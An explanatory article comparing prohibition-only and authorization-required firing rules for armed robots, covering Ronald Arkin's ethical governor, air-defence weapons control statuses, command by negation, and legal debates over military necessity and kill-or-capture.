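# Military necessity as a condition of firing for armed robots

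## What is the difference between "not forbidden" and "authorized"?

Military necessity, as a condition of firing, is a design rule for armed robots. A robot that follows it may use lethal force only when its mission calls for force against the particular target. It is not enough that no rule forbids the shot. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, set out the best-known version in 2007 and tied it to a principle in the law of war, the international rules on how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. (Lawyers also call these rules international humanitarian law.)

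Suppose a commander sends an armed ground robot to stop a supply convoy. On the way, the robot comes across a lone enemy soldier. He is in uniform, carries a rifle, and is neither wounded nor surrendering, and no civilians are nearby, so he is a lawful target. But he has nothing to do with the convoy, has not noticed the robot, and could not warn anyone if he had. May the robot fire?

Suppose a robot ordered to stop a convoy detects a soldier standing in a field some miles away. Whether it may shoot him depends on which of two rules its designers chose. Under the prohibition-only rule, a robot may fire whenever no prohibition applies. A prohibition is a constraint that blocks firing in stated conditions. None covers this soldier, so the robot may shoot him. Under the licensing rule, a robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one authorization does. An authorization is any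 positive, recorded ground for using force against a target or a class of targets. The order to stop the convoy authorizes force against the trucks and their escort but not against this soldier, so the robot may not shoot him.

| Does a prohibition apply? | Does an authorization apply? | Example from the convoy mission | Prohibition-only rule | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A convoy truck on an empty stretch of road | May fire | May fire |
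| No | No | The lone soldier | **May fire** | **Must hold** |
| Yes | Yes | A convoy truck in a crowded market | Must hold | Must hold |
| Yes | No | A farmer on a tractor | Must hold | Must hold |

The two rules give different results for only one case in the table, the lone soldier. If both robots have the same list of prohibitions, the prohibition-only rule permits every shot that the licensing rule permits, because the licensing rule only adds a requirement.

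How many targets the authorization requirement rules out depends on how the commander words the order. Suppose an enemy soldier is in the valley but not in the convoy. If the order is to "stop the convoy", the robot is not authorized to fire on him. If the order is to "engage all enemy combatants in the valley", it is, and the "not forbidden" and "authorized" rules give the same answer.

### Where the prohibitions come from

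Many of the prohibitions come from the law of war, which separates combatants, broadly the members of the armed forces, from civilians. Enemy combatants are lawful targets because of who they are, and on the usual reading they remain so while asleep or in retreat. They become protected when surrender, capture or wounds take them out of the fight. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality protects the shoppers around the truck in the market by forbidding attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

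Because combatants are targets by status, there can be a good many people in a war whom it is lawful to kill and pointless to kill. (Whether the legal doctrine of necessity already forbids some of those killings is a matter of dispute among lawyers.)

Rules of engagement are the other main source of authorizations and prohibitions for a robot's designers. These are orders from a military authority stating when, where, against whom and how its units may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. The U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-01.44 (July 2022) gives the standard American definition, under which these directives set out the "circumstances and limitations" of combat. Rules of engagement therefore contain grounds for firing as well as prohibitions on it.

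Soldiers keep all this in their heads. For a robot, somebody has to write it down in a form that software can test and decide where the test should run. The usual suggestion is to put it between the robot's decision and its weapon. One part of the software proposes to fire at a target, and a separate part compares the proposal with the stored constraints and either passes it on to the weapon or suppresses it. Separating the two has the advantage that the check stays the same however the proposal was produced.

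However, the check relies only on sensor data. If the recognition software mislabels a school bus as a convoy truck, the bus counts as an authorized target and triggers no prohibition, so either rule allows the robot to fire at it.

### Arkin's proposal

Arkin was a professor of computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory, and the US Army Research Office funded the work. His version of the check is the "ethical governor". In a 2017 essay for UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, he described its two tests: the proposed attack must violate no prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and a positive constraint from a human commander must be present, which is the licensing rule. Arkin calls the positive constraint an "obligation", a stronger word than "authorization".

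Arkin's larger aim was to show that robots could one day obey the law of war better than people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cited a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which roughly one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants or needlessly damaging their property. He argued that a robot feels no anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. He called his own steps towards such a machine very preliminary, and in the 2017 essay he still estimated that this kind of technology was a decade or two away from battlefield use.

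### When nobody foresaw the situation

People who write rules miss some cases. Suppose the programmers defined surrender as raised hands or a white flag, and the robot meets enemy conscripts who have thrown away their rifles and are walking home. A lawyer might need time to work out what protection these men have. None of the robot's prohibitions covers them, so under the prohibition-only rule it may open fire. The licensing rule requires it to hold fire, because the men are not the convoy and no other order mentions them.

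The two rules differ most fundamentally in cases that the written instructions don't cover. Under "not forbidden," the robot shoots by default, and under "authorized," it doesn't. Network engineers face the same choice when they set up a firewall. They can block known bad traffic and let the rest through, or admit known good traffic and drop the rest.

Gaps of this kind are likely. In the UNODA essay, Arkin reviewed the known difficulties of turning ethical codes into software. The codes are abstract, their conditions are imprecise and change meaning with context, and their rules conflict in particular cases. Even when a rule plainly applies, it is often unclear what action follows. He was writing about machine ethics in general, but these difficulties matter most for a robot whose only safeguard is a list of prohibitions, because every omission from the list leaves someone unprotected.

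Omissions under the licensing rule can also do harm. If the enemy welds steel plate onto a farm lorry and drives it at a friendly patrol, and no authorization in the robot's memory covers an armoured farm lorry or an attack on a patrol, the robot is not allowed to fire, even though it could stop the lorry. The people harmed by a forgotten line are now those the robot fails to defend, rather than those it shoots wrongly. For a machine sent out to attack, this seems better, because someone can often take the shot later, while a killing can't be undone. The argument is much weaker for a machine that guards people.

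Requiring an authorization makes up for forgotten prohibitions only among targets that the commander did not name. If the same conscripts were hitching a lift home in the back of a convoy truck, an authorization would cover the truck, the surrender rule would still fail to match, and the robot would be allowed to fire under both rules.

### Both rules in air defence

Armed forces already use both rules, and air defence shows them most clearly. A missile crew may have very little time to work out whether a radar contact is a bomber, an airliner or one of its own side's aircraft. Commanders therefore settle in advance how much a crew must know before it fires. They do this by declaring a weapons control status for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army manual lists three:

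- **Weapons free** is the least restrictive. Crews may engage any target that they have not positively identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement and the law of war.
- **Weapons tight** is the normal status. Crews may fire only on targets that they have identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- **Weapons hold** is the most restrictive. Crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

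In a 2025 advisory on air base defence, the U.S. Air Force still lists weapons control status as one of the three tools commanders use to manage the air battle.

Under weapons free, a crew may shoot down an aircraft that nobody can identify, because only a friendly identification would stop them. Under weapons tight, they must wait until the aircraft is identified as hostile. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the default is different. Weapons free works like the prohibition-only rule, and the other two statuses work like the licensing rule.

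The likeness is imperfect. Under weapons tight, the crew needs to know only that the aircraft is hostile, and nothing further about the mission. The lone soldier in the field is plainly hostile, so a ground robot under an equivalent rule could shoot him. Sparing him would take something like weapons hold, which requires an order to fire. Weapons free is a status that a commander has to declare, so crews under it already act on a very wide authorization and, within it, check only for prohibitions. As in the example of the valley, an authorization can be so broad that checking for it changes nothing.

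Soldiers keep the right of self-defence under all three statuses. The Army treats it as inherent in every rule of engagement, so no commander has to grant it afresh. Under the licensing rule, however, designers who want a robot to shoot back when the lone soldier shoots at it must add self-defence as another authorization. Arkin's view that a robot need not put its own survival first suggests they could leave it out, though they would lose some robots as a result.

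Commanders can also control individual engagements with fire control orders. An "engage" order directs or authorizes a unit to attack a single designated target.

### Command by negation and positive command

Weapons control statuses settle what a crew may shoot at. They leave open whether the crew has to ask first.

Under positive command, a superior must approve an engagement before any shot is fired. The Army's air defenders do this in what they call the centralized mode, in which a higher echelon must authorize each engagement. NATO forces use a version of this at sea. According to *AJP-3.1* (2025), NATO's doctrine for maritime operations, the maritime commander authorizes surface combatant engagements by other components, such as land forces, within the maritime area.

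Under command by negation, the crew can act without asking permission. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018) describes how this works in the navy. A senior officer delegates a function, such as defence against aircraft, to a subordinate, who takes whatever action it requires without delay and keeps the senior officer informed. Silence counts as consent, and the senior officer steps in only to stop or change something.

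Navies adopted command by veto because fighting at sea became faster. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, dates the practice to the Second World War and the years up to the 1950s, when aircraft, radar and guided weapons sped up naval fighting until no captain could stay alert and informed around the clock. An incoming missile now gets miles closer during a few seconds of hesitation. Australia's Hobart-class destroyers extend the same arrangement to a machine. A crew member can set the Aegis combat system to launch a missile when a threat meets certain parameters, and the system then does so unless somebody watching intervenes.

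Under command by negation, the officer on watch works within defined limits and mostly from a set of planned responses. The captain has approved those responses beforehand, as a class, and the officer may then fire an individual shot unless the captain objects. The lack of a veto does not authorize actions outside those limits. An officer who sank a passing fishing boat, for example, could not use the captain's failure to object as a defence.

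Navies don't use it for everything, either. The Australian article limits it to defensive and procedural actions because an attacker is seldom under the same time pressure. Its counter-example is the Tomahawk, a land-attack cruise missile. A higher headquarters plans and approves the Tomahawk's mission, and the ship's captain never delegates the decision to launch strike weapons to a warfare officer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make a similar distinction. The officer in tactical command lets subordinates counter threats to the force but keeps close control of power projection.

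By that standard, the shot at the lone soldier needs authorization, as a Tomahawk strike does. The robot is on the attack, the soldier threatens nobody, and there is no harm in waiting for approval.

There may be nobody available to authorize the robot to fire. Arkin named the loss of communications as one of the pressures towards autonomy, since armies want robots that keep working when the link goes down. A US air-defence unit that loses all contact with its headquarters switches to what the U.S. Army calls autonomous operations and decides for itself under the latest rules of engagement it received. A robot under the licensing rule would need something similar. Without a link, it cannot ask about a soldier when it meets him, so it has to carry an authorization that a commander wrote before anyone knew whom it would meet.

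## Does military necessity in law permit killing or limit it?

Arkin tied his rule to military necessity, the principle that links lawful force in war to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Some lawyers treat the principle as the reason soldiers may kill, while others think it also forbids killing that serves no such purpose. If the second group is right, the lone soldier in the field may already have some legal protection, and a robot that spares him would only be obeying the law.

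### From the Lieber Code to Nuremberg

The doctrine first appeared prominently in the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States* (1863), which Francis Lieber drafted for the Union in the American Civil War. Article 14 confines necessity to measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and also lawful. Article 15 allows "all direct destruction of life or limb" of armed enemies, along with unavoidable harm to other people. Article 16 forbids cruelty, revenge, poison and the wanton devastation of a district.

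Article 14 looks strict on its own, since hardly any single death is indispensable to winning a war. Article 15 avoids this problem by treating the killing of armed enemies as necessary in general. None of the three articles settles whether military necessity permits killing an armed enemy whose death would achieve nothing.

For property, however, the Lieber Code had a rule much like the licensing rule. Article 44 prohibited, on pain of death or other severe punishment, all destruction of property that an authorized officer had not commanded. A Union soldier therefore needed an order to burn a barn, but under article 15 he could shoot an armed Confederate without one.

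In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states gave up explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams. They wanted to fix the point at which the necessities of war should give way to humanity. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling men is enough for this. That reasoning supports the view that soldiers should capture enemies rather than kill them when they easily can, although the only rule the states drew from it was the ban on these bullets.

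Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 uses necessity differently, as an exception to a ban. It forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (Michael Schmitt, 2010) lists similar clauses in later treaties, on property in occupied territory, cultural sites and relief work. None of these clauses makes killing an enemy soldier depend on necessity.

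Before the First World War, some German writers argued that extreme necessity released an army from the law of war altogether, for example when breaking the law was the only way out of severe danger. This doctrine was called *Kriegsraison*. Elihu Root, then president of the American Society of International Law, warned in 1921 that either the doctrine or international law would have to be abandoned.

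After the Second World War, German generals used a version of the argument to justify killing civilians in reprisal during occupation. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected it in 1948, in the Hostages case. The judges held that necessity does not excuse breaking a rule, and added that "International law is prohibitive law." On that description, the law works rather like the prohibition-only rule, since it forbids some acts and leaves armies to decide on the rest.

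Even so, both sides of the later dispute could use one sentence in the judgment. It describes necessity as permitting any amount and kind of lawful force that makes the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money", so one side could stress "any amount" and the other "least possible".

The same tribunal also applied article 23(g) to the German army's scorched-earth retreat through Finnmark, in northern Norway, in 1944. It found evidence that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but it declined to convict the commander on that charge because he had honestly believed it was necessary. Necessity is therefore a judgement that someone makes with limited information. A commander who writes an authorization for a robot makes that judgement earlier and with less information.

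### Three readings

Lawyers now widely accept that military necessity cannot override a rule that makes no exception for it, but they still disagree about its role in the law. The fullest analysis is *Military necessity* (2017), a doctoral thesis by the international lawyer Nobuo Hayashi, which distinguishes several uses of the term that earlier writers had conflated.

In one use, military necessity is a reason already built into the rules. Schmitt holds that states weighed military needs against humanity when they negotiated each treaty, and that soldiers apply the resulting text without repeating the weighing. He denies that necessity limits military operations, though he admits in a footnote that he once thought it did. The US Air Force had taken that earlier view in a 1976 pamphlet, which it withdrew in 2006.

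Another use is as an exception, available only where a rule expressly provides for one, as article 23(g) does. Hayashi finds four conditions for it. Suppose a commander burns down a farmhouse to clear a line of fire:

- He must act mainly for a specific military purpose.
- The burning must be required for that purpose. It has to be relevant, it has to be the least harmful of the measures reasonably available, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the gain.
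- The purpose must be lawful.
- The burning must comply with the rest of the law of war.

If he fails any of these, he has broken the ban on destroying property. On Hayashi's account, there is no separate rule against unnecessary acts.

These two readings are compatible, and Schmitt accepts both. The controversy is over the view that necessity is an extra limit, under which an attack that violates no specific rule is still unlawful if it was militarily unnecessary. Leiden University's *Military Necessity* (2017), a notice of Hayashi's thesis defence, describes this as one of two influential views of the subject. The authorities Hayashi cites for it include the British law-of-war manual of 2004 and a US Navy handbook of 2007.

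Hayashi calls the extra-limit reading "counter-*Kriegsräson*" because it is the mirror image of the German doctrine. He thinks it rests on two mistaken claims. The first is that the absence of necessity gives lawmakers a reason to ban something. In his view it gives them none, because necessity is "indifferent" and leaves an army free to do what would help it win or not to do it. An army that spends a day shelling an empty hill has fought badly but has broken no law by wasting its shells. The second claim is that necessity still applies separately after lawmakers have written the rules. Hayashi replies that an unqualified rule excludes it, so necessity can't tighten such a rule any more than it can loosen one.

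The empty hill is an easy case because the army harms only itself. Shooting the lone soldier harms someone else, so lawmakers may have reason to care whether his death was pointless. Hayashi's theory can address this worry through the principle of humanity. Unlike necessity, humanity imposes duties, and Hayashi accepts that some of them may still apply after the rules are written and make an otherwise lawful act unlawful. In the Swedish Defence University's interview *Nobuo Hayashi* (2023), he described applying this principle to the killing of enemy soldiers as one of his more contentious ideas. He therefore rejects the extra-limit reading but does not quite rule out its result.

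Schmitt also concedes that the law of war does not follow the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. He bases this on the Martens Clause, in which states declared in the Hague treaties that people remain under the protection of the laws of humanity and the public conscience where the written rules run out. This supports the licensing rule less than it may seem to, because he applies the clause only to matters that treaties don't cover, and he thinks they already cover attacks on enemy soldiers. The clause would matter more for the conscripts who had thrown away their rifles and were walking home, if no written rule fitted them. Even then, it would require respect for humanity but not an order.

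### Can necessity create a duty to attack?

Arkin calls his positive condition an "obligation", but that word has no basis in the legal doctrine. Hayashi firmly maintains that necessity never obliges anyone to attack or to hold back. The law of war is not meant to determine who wins, so there is no reason for it to require either side to fight well. It allows armies to intern prisoners of war because internment is generally useful to them, but armies may choose not to.

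In 1944 Allied commanders disagreed about whether to destroy the abbey of Monte Cassino, on a hill in the German defensive line in Italy. Generals Tuker and Freyberg were in favour and General Clark was against. Hayashi thinks each side's view of what was militarily necessary was reasonable on the facts it had. If necessity created duties, one side would have been urging the Allies to break the law, but one can think that one side was mistaken without believing that.

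Soldiers' duties to attack come from orders and military discipline, and perhaps also from morality, not from the law of war. Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, argues that soldiers have a moral duty, attached to their role, to use lethal force to win just wars. An order to stop a convoy can oblige a unit to attack it, while the law of war only permits the attack. The legal doctrine can therefore support a rule that permits a robot to attack, but any requirement to attack has to come from the commander.

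### The kill-or-capture dispute

Lawyers argued about the extra-limit reading fairly quietly until 2009. That year the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Most of the document concerns civilians who join the fighting, but Part IX covers everyone whom it is lawful to attack. Under this part, attackers may use no more force than they need, in the situation they face, to achieve "a legitimate military purpose".

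The ICRC relied on a maxim of Jean Pictet, one of its former vice-presidents, that soldiers should not wound an enemy if capturing him would put him out of action, and must not kill him if wounding him would.

The reaction was fierce. The ICRC had consulted outside experts for years, but they could not agree, and it published the document as its own view. Ryan Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, reports that several of the experts said Part IX had come late and surprised them. W. Hays Parks, an American colonel and one of the best-known military lawyers of his time, subtitled his reply "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect" and called the theory "flawed beyond repair". Goodman says much of the later criticism relies on Parks's article.

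Schmitt, who had been one of the experts, objected that the law already deals with needless killing by forbidding armies to refuse quarter or to attack people who have surrendered. He also argued that Part IX would give the soldier a decision that now rests with his opponent, who can end the danger by surrendering. Fighters need clear rules, he said, and would lose them if they had to weigh necessity against humanity before each shot.

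Other critics stress the danger of hesitation. A soldier who stops to consider whether he could wound a man instead of killing him may die while he is thinking. This is probably the most persuasive objection when the soldier is human, but it is much weaker when the attacker is a robot. If a robot waits too long, its owners may lose only the robot, unless it is protecting people. Schmitt's point about surrender applies equally to robots and soldiers because it doesn't depend on who is at risk.

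Goodman defends a narrower duty than the ICRC's and gives it a different legal basis, Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplemented the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 prohibits superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight, and Goodman includes those who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy. He derives from these articles a ban on *manifestly* unnecessary killing, which applies when the attackers could capture or wound the enemy just as easily and without endangering themselves.

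Goodman illustrates the problem with invented cases. A special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower, with his back turned, unaware of them. They could easily capture him, but they shoot him in the head. In another case, an enemy fighter hides at the bottom of a well with a handgun, no food and no rope. The platoon above him is in no hurry, but its officer orders three grenades dropped down the well. Neither man has surrendered, so both killings are lawful on the view that a combatant stays a lawful target until he offers to surrender. Goodman thinks the law forbids such killings when they bring no military advantage.

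Goodman also disputes the critics' history, which treated the duty to capture as Pictet's personal idea that governments rejected in the 1970s and the ICRC later revived. He calls this at best a serious oversimplification and points to other authorities that both sides had overlooked. But part of the disagreement is about who counts as out of the fight, and Hayashi places the exchange between Goodman and Schmitt under that question. If the man in the well counts, the ordinary prohibition on attacking people who are out of the fight protects him without a separate principle of necessity.

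Greenawalt (2018), in *Targeted Capture*, argues that the principle of necessity itself limits killing, through a test of motive and a test of expected results. Under the first, attackers may not prefer killing to capture for reasons unrelated to military advantage, such as retribution, raising morale, or avoiding diplomatic embarrassment or a trial. Under the second, they must have grounds to expect some military advantage from using lethal force. Greenawalt grants that the main legal sources contain no explicit duty to capture when capture is feasible. His argument therefore rests on what the principle implies, and lawyers who think the existing rules already account for necessity have little reason to accept it.

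The US government sided with the critics on the central point. According to Greenawalt, the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015 edition, updated December 2016) "squarely repudiates" a duty to choose less harmful means. The department revised the manual again in July 2023, so his account cannot establish its current position. From 2011, US officials expressed a preference for nonlethal force in counterterrorism operations when feasible, but they presented it as policy rather than law. Greenawalt found it unclear whether this preference had changed any operations.

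The two camps are unlikely to persuade each other soon because, as Luban (2013) explains in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, they reason from different premises. Military lawyers start from necessity and assume that regulation has to accommodate it, whereas humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. They disagree about sources and methods as well as particular rules, so citing another treaty article rarely settles their disputes.

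### Arkin's definition and the law on military objectives

Arkin did not enter this dispute. He took a definition of military necessity from a US Army source, under which one may target something if the law of war does not prohibit doing so and it will produce a military advantage. Like the licensing rule, the definition has one negative condition and one positive, a structure that probably appealed to him as a software designer.

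However, the positive half resembles the law on military objectives more than the doctrine of necessity. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Hayashi warns against equating the two ideas, since necessity is about conduct and a military objective is a kind of thing.

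Article 52(2) applies its two-part test only to objects. Before an army shells a barn, it needs reason to think that the barn is helping the enemy and that destroying it would bring an advantage. The army needs no such reason under the article to shoot an enemy soldier, because his status makes him a target. The law of war has therefore had a rule like the licensing rule, in some form, since Lieber's article 44, but it applies to buildings and vehicles. Arkin's proposal would apply a similar rule to enemy soldiers.

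The Army's definition alone would let the robot shoot the man in the field. Killing him produces a military advantage of a kind, since an army with one soldier fewer is slightly weaker, and no prohibition protects him. The robot has to hold fire only because Arkin replaced "advantage" with a narrower condition, that a mission rule calls for force against the target. That was a design decision, which neither the Army's definition nor article 52(2) requires.

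### How far the licensing rule goes beyond the law

How much the licensing rule adds depends on which reading of necessity is correct. To see the difference, suppose one of the convoy's guards has run out of ammunition and is trapped in a ditch, where troops travelling with the robot could seize him without risk. He shouts that he will not surrender. The order to stop the convoy covers its guards.

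| View of the law | The lone soldier | The trapped guard |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity as built into the rules (Schmitt) | May fire | May fire, unless he counts as out of the fight |
| Necessity as an express exception (Hayashi) | May fire, since no such clause covers him | May fire, unless he counts as out of the fight |
| Extra limit in the ICRC's Part IX | Depends on what counts as the military purpose | Must capture |
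| Ban on manifestly unnecessary killing (Goodman) | May fire, unless capture is just as easy and safe | Must capture |
| **Licensing rule, with no added duty to capture** | **Must hold** | **May fire, unless he counts as out of the fight** |

If Schmitt or Hayashi is right about necessity, the licensing rule goes well beyond the law. A robot that spares the lone soldier follows a policy that its owners have chosen, as they might choose strict rules of engagement. They could drop the policy tomorrow without breaking the law of war. (Hayashi's more contentious suggestion about humanity might narrow this gap, but it would not make the robot wait for an order.)

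If the ICRC or Goodman is right, the gap is smaller but remains. Both assume that an army has a legitimate interest in putting an enemy soldier out of action, and their rules compare ways of doing so. The licensing rule depends on whether this mission gives the robot any reason to act against him. When the robot cannot capture the lone soldier, Goodman's rule lets it shoot him, but the licensing rule still doesn't. The ICRC's wording comes closest to Arkin's condition, but only if "a legitimate military purpose" means the purpose of the particular operation. If weakening the enemy's army also counts, the soldier's death serves that purpose.

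The licensing rule can fall short of the law in the case of the trapped guard. It permits a shot that Goodman and the ICRC would forbid, because an authorization covers the guard and the rule doesn't require the robot to compare killing him with capturing him. Designers who accept a duty to capture would have to add it to the robot's list of prohibitions and give the robot a way to recognize when capture is safe.

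The licensing rule also fails Greenawalt's test of motive. A commander who wants to kill a man to avoid putting him on trial can write an authorization that names the man. The robot would find a valid order and no prohibition, so the rule would let it fire.

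## How did Arkin's design make an obligation a condition of firing?

Arkin expressed the licensing rule in logic in a 2007 technical report, and over the next two years he and his students at Georgia Tech built parts of the design in software. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), makes four main recommendations. A component called the ethical governor should suppress unethical actions after the rest of the robot's software has proposed them. Designers should also build ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour from the start. If the robot still acts unethically, something like an emotion should change that behaviour. Finally, a program should advise human operators about their responsibility for sending the robot out. Of these parts, the ethical governor is the one that checks for an obligation.

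### The permission-to-fire formula

Arkin's design forbids lethal force by default. The robot may fire only if at least one of what Arkin called "obligating constraints" applies. These are mission rules that call for lethal force in a stated situation. He named this condition the Obligated Lethality Requirement. The robot needs no special justification to drive, watch or report.

Arkin argued that permission alone does not justify killing, and he tied the further requirement of an obligation to military necessity. A shot can violate no prohibition and still serve no military purpose. The people who order a mission set its purpose, so the design looks to the rules of engagement for a positive reason to fire. The requirement also helps with accountability, which Arkin wanted "engineered into these systems from the onset". If a robot kills only under a mission rule, investigators can later find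 the rule and ask who issued it.

An obligation requirement holds robots to a stricter standard than many lawyers think the law sets for soldiers. In an online survey that Arkin's group ran for the same project, 66% of participants favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. Roboticists and the general public leaned towards higher standards more than policymakers and people with military experience did. This is weak evidence of public support for Arkin's particular rule, because the finding is about ethical standards in general and the typical participant was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots.

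In Arkin's notation, ρ (rho) is the response that the robot's control software proposes, such as launching a missile at a truck. P is the set of all responses the robot could make, and P_l-unethical is the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor must keep responses in P_l-unethical from reaching the weapons. If ρ belongs to that set, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot doesn't fire.

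To decide whether a lethal response is ethical, the governor consults a set of constraints, C, and works out whether the robot has permission to fire:

PTF = (∀c ∈ C_Forbidden: c is upheld) ∧ (∃c ∈ C_Obligate: c is true)

The symbols mean the following:

- PTF is permission to fire, which is either true or false.
- C_Forbidden is the set of prohibitions in force on the mission, and C_Obligate is the set of obligating constraints in force.
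- c is any single constraint, and ∈ means "in".
- ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∧ means "and".

In words, the robot has permission to fire if the shot would respect every prohibition and at least one obligating constraint is true.

An obligating constraint is true when the situation it describes exists. Each constraint contains a logical expression, which the software checks against the robot's information about its surroundings. In the prototype's rule on cultural property, for example, the expression is true if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition then applies, and PTF is false. PTF can be true only if the expression in every prohibition is false and the expression in at least one obligating constraint is true.

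The design bans killing by default because it requires "at least one" true obligation before the robot can fire. If a technician starts the robot with no constraints in its memory, a shot can't breach any prohibition, but no obligation is true either, so the robot must hold fire. Under the prohibition-only rule, the same robot could shoot at anything.

Adding a prohibition can therefore only reduce the shots the robot may take, while adding an obligating constraint can only increase them. If a careless programmer writes too many prohibitions to make the robot safer, this mainly harms the mission. Too many obligations from a careless commander produce something like the order to engage all enemy combatants in the valley.

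Arkin's design stores the constraints in two memories. A long-term memory holds the law of war, which changes little from one mission to the next, and a short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Both contain prohibitions, but only the short-term memory contains obligating constraints. This matches the legal position that soldiers' duties to attack come from their orders, not from the law of war.

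If a prohibition and an obligation both apply, the prohibition always wins. An order that convoys must be engaged won't make the robot bomb a convoy parked against a hospital. (This is one reason to doubt that "obligation" is the right word.)

### The algorithm step by step

In the 2009 prototype, the governor runs these tests inside a loop:

1. **Check that the loop may run.** The robot must have general authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have assumed responsibility. The loop runs only while all three hold.
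2. **Check the identification.** The robot's sensors supply a class for each possible target, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, λ (lambda). Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ (tau), for each class. If λ is too low, the robot may not attack, though it could move to get a better view.
3. **Check the prohibitions.** If any prohibition applies, the robot holds fire. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem, looks for another plan and continues the mission.
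4. **Check the obligations.** If no obligating constraint is true, the robot holds fire and continues the mission.
5. **Choose a weapon and a point of release.** The robot looks for a way to destroy the target without causing more harm than the mission tolerates. If there is none, it holds fire.
6. **Fire.**

With the lone soldier in the field, the robot gets as far as step 4. It has authority to use force on its mission, it has identified him with confidence, and no prohibition applies to him. But the only obligation in its memory concerns the convoy, so it drives on without firing. Step 4, a single "if" statement, is the only difference between the licensing rule and the prohibition-only rule. Without it, the robot would go straight to choosing a weapon.

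When a prohibition stops an attack, the algorithm has the robot report it and replan, but when an obligation is missing, the robot just continues. This makes sense for the lone soldier, whom the robot never needed to shoot. It makes less sense for the armoured farm lorry that the enemy drives at a friendly patrol, because a commander would want to know at once that the robot had found a dangerous target and had no rule that covered it. Arkin's team also described a fuller arrangement, in which the governor sends the robot's planning software a message about any unsatisfied constraint, including a missing obligation, so that the robot or a human commander can respond. Designers who adopt the licensing rule should probably keep that message, because it would reveal a forgotten authorization.

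The algorithm tests the prohibitions before the obligations, so if a prohibition stops an attack, it never checks whether there was an obligation to attack. The robot's records therefore can't show whether there was one. The order doesn't change which shots the robot may take, because an attack has to pass both tests.

The software works out the facts again each time the control system proposes an action. One module turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone", and posts them where the other modules can read them. Another module fetches the active constraints from memory. A logic interpreter checks the statements against the constraints. If a test fails, it sends a message to a gateway between the control system and the weapons, and the gateway removes the lethal part of the action. An obligation can therefore be true when the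 robot first sees a truck and false a minute later, if the truck has left the area the rule describes. The rule stays in memory, however, and has no expiry date.

### Four uses of "military necessity"

The term "military necessity" appears in four places in Arkin's design, with a different job in each.

Military necessity appears first as a condition for entering the algorithm's loop. Whether it exists is a yes-or-no question that the algorithm doesn't work out, so the answer has to come from outside the algorithm. The robot also needs the answer before it has examined a particular target. The question therefore seems to be about the mission as a whole, such as whether there is a military reason to stop the convoy. If the question is about the mission, the condition can't protect the lone soldier, because the reason for stopping the convoy still exists when the robot meets him.

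Military necessity is also one of the five classes used to label every constraint. The others are proportionality, discrimination (telling lawful targets from protected people), double intention, and "other". Double intention is the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers should try to reduce harm to civilians as well as not intending it. The software uses these labels only to decide the order in which it processes the constraints, so relabeling a constraint shouldn't change whether the robot fires.

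Arkin's design applies military necessity through the mission obligation. Before the mission, someone decides that destroying enemy convoys, for example, is worth killing for, and writes a rule to that effect. The robot checks only whether a target fits the description in the rule, not whether destroying it is necessary.

Finally, the prototype gives each target a military necessity rating from 1 to 5, which amounts to its priority. The rating sets how much collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) the robot may cause:

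- At level 1, the robot may attack only if it expects no collateral damage.
- At level 2, it may cause low collateral damage.
- At levels 3 and 4, it may cause medium collateral damage.
- At level 5, it may cause high collateral damage.

Levels 3 and 4 are identical, so raising a target from 3 to 4 has no effect. Arkin's team chose all the values purely for illustration, not as a proposal for how many civilians a robot may kill.

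A higher rating allows more harm, whereas the obligation uses necessity to restrain the robot. The rating functions much like "military advantage" in the legal rule of proportionality, where a greater expected advantage can justify greater harm to civilians.

The rating can't replace the obligation. All five levels permit an attack that causes no collateral damage, and the table has no level 0 for a target that isn't worth attacking. The lone soldier has no civilians near him, so even at level 1 the table would let the robot shoot him, and only the check for an obligation prevents it.

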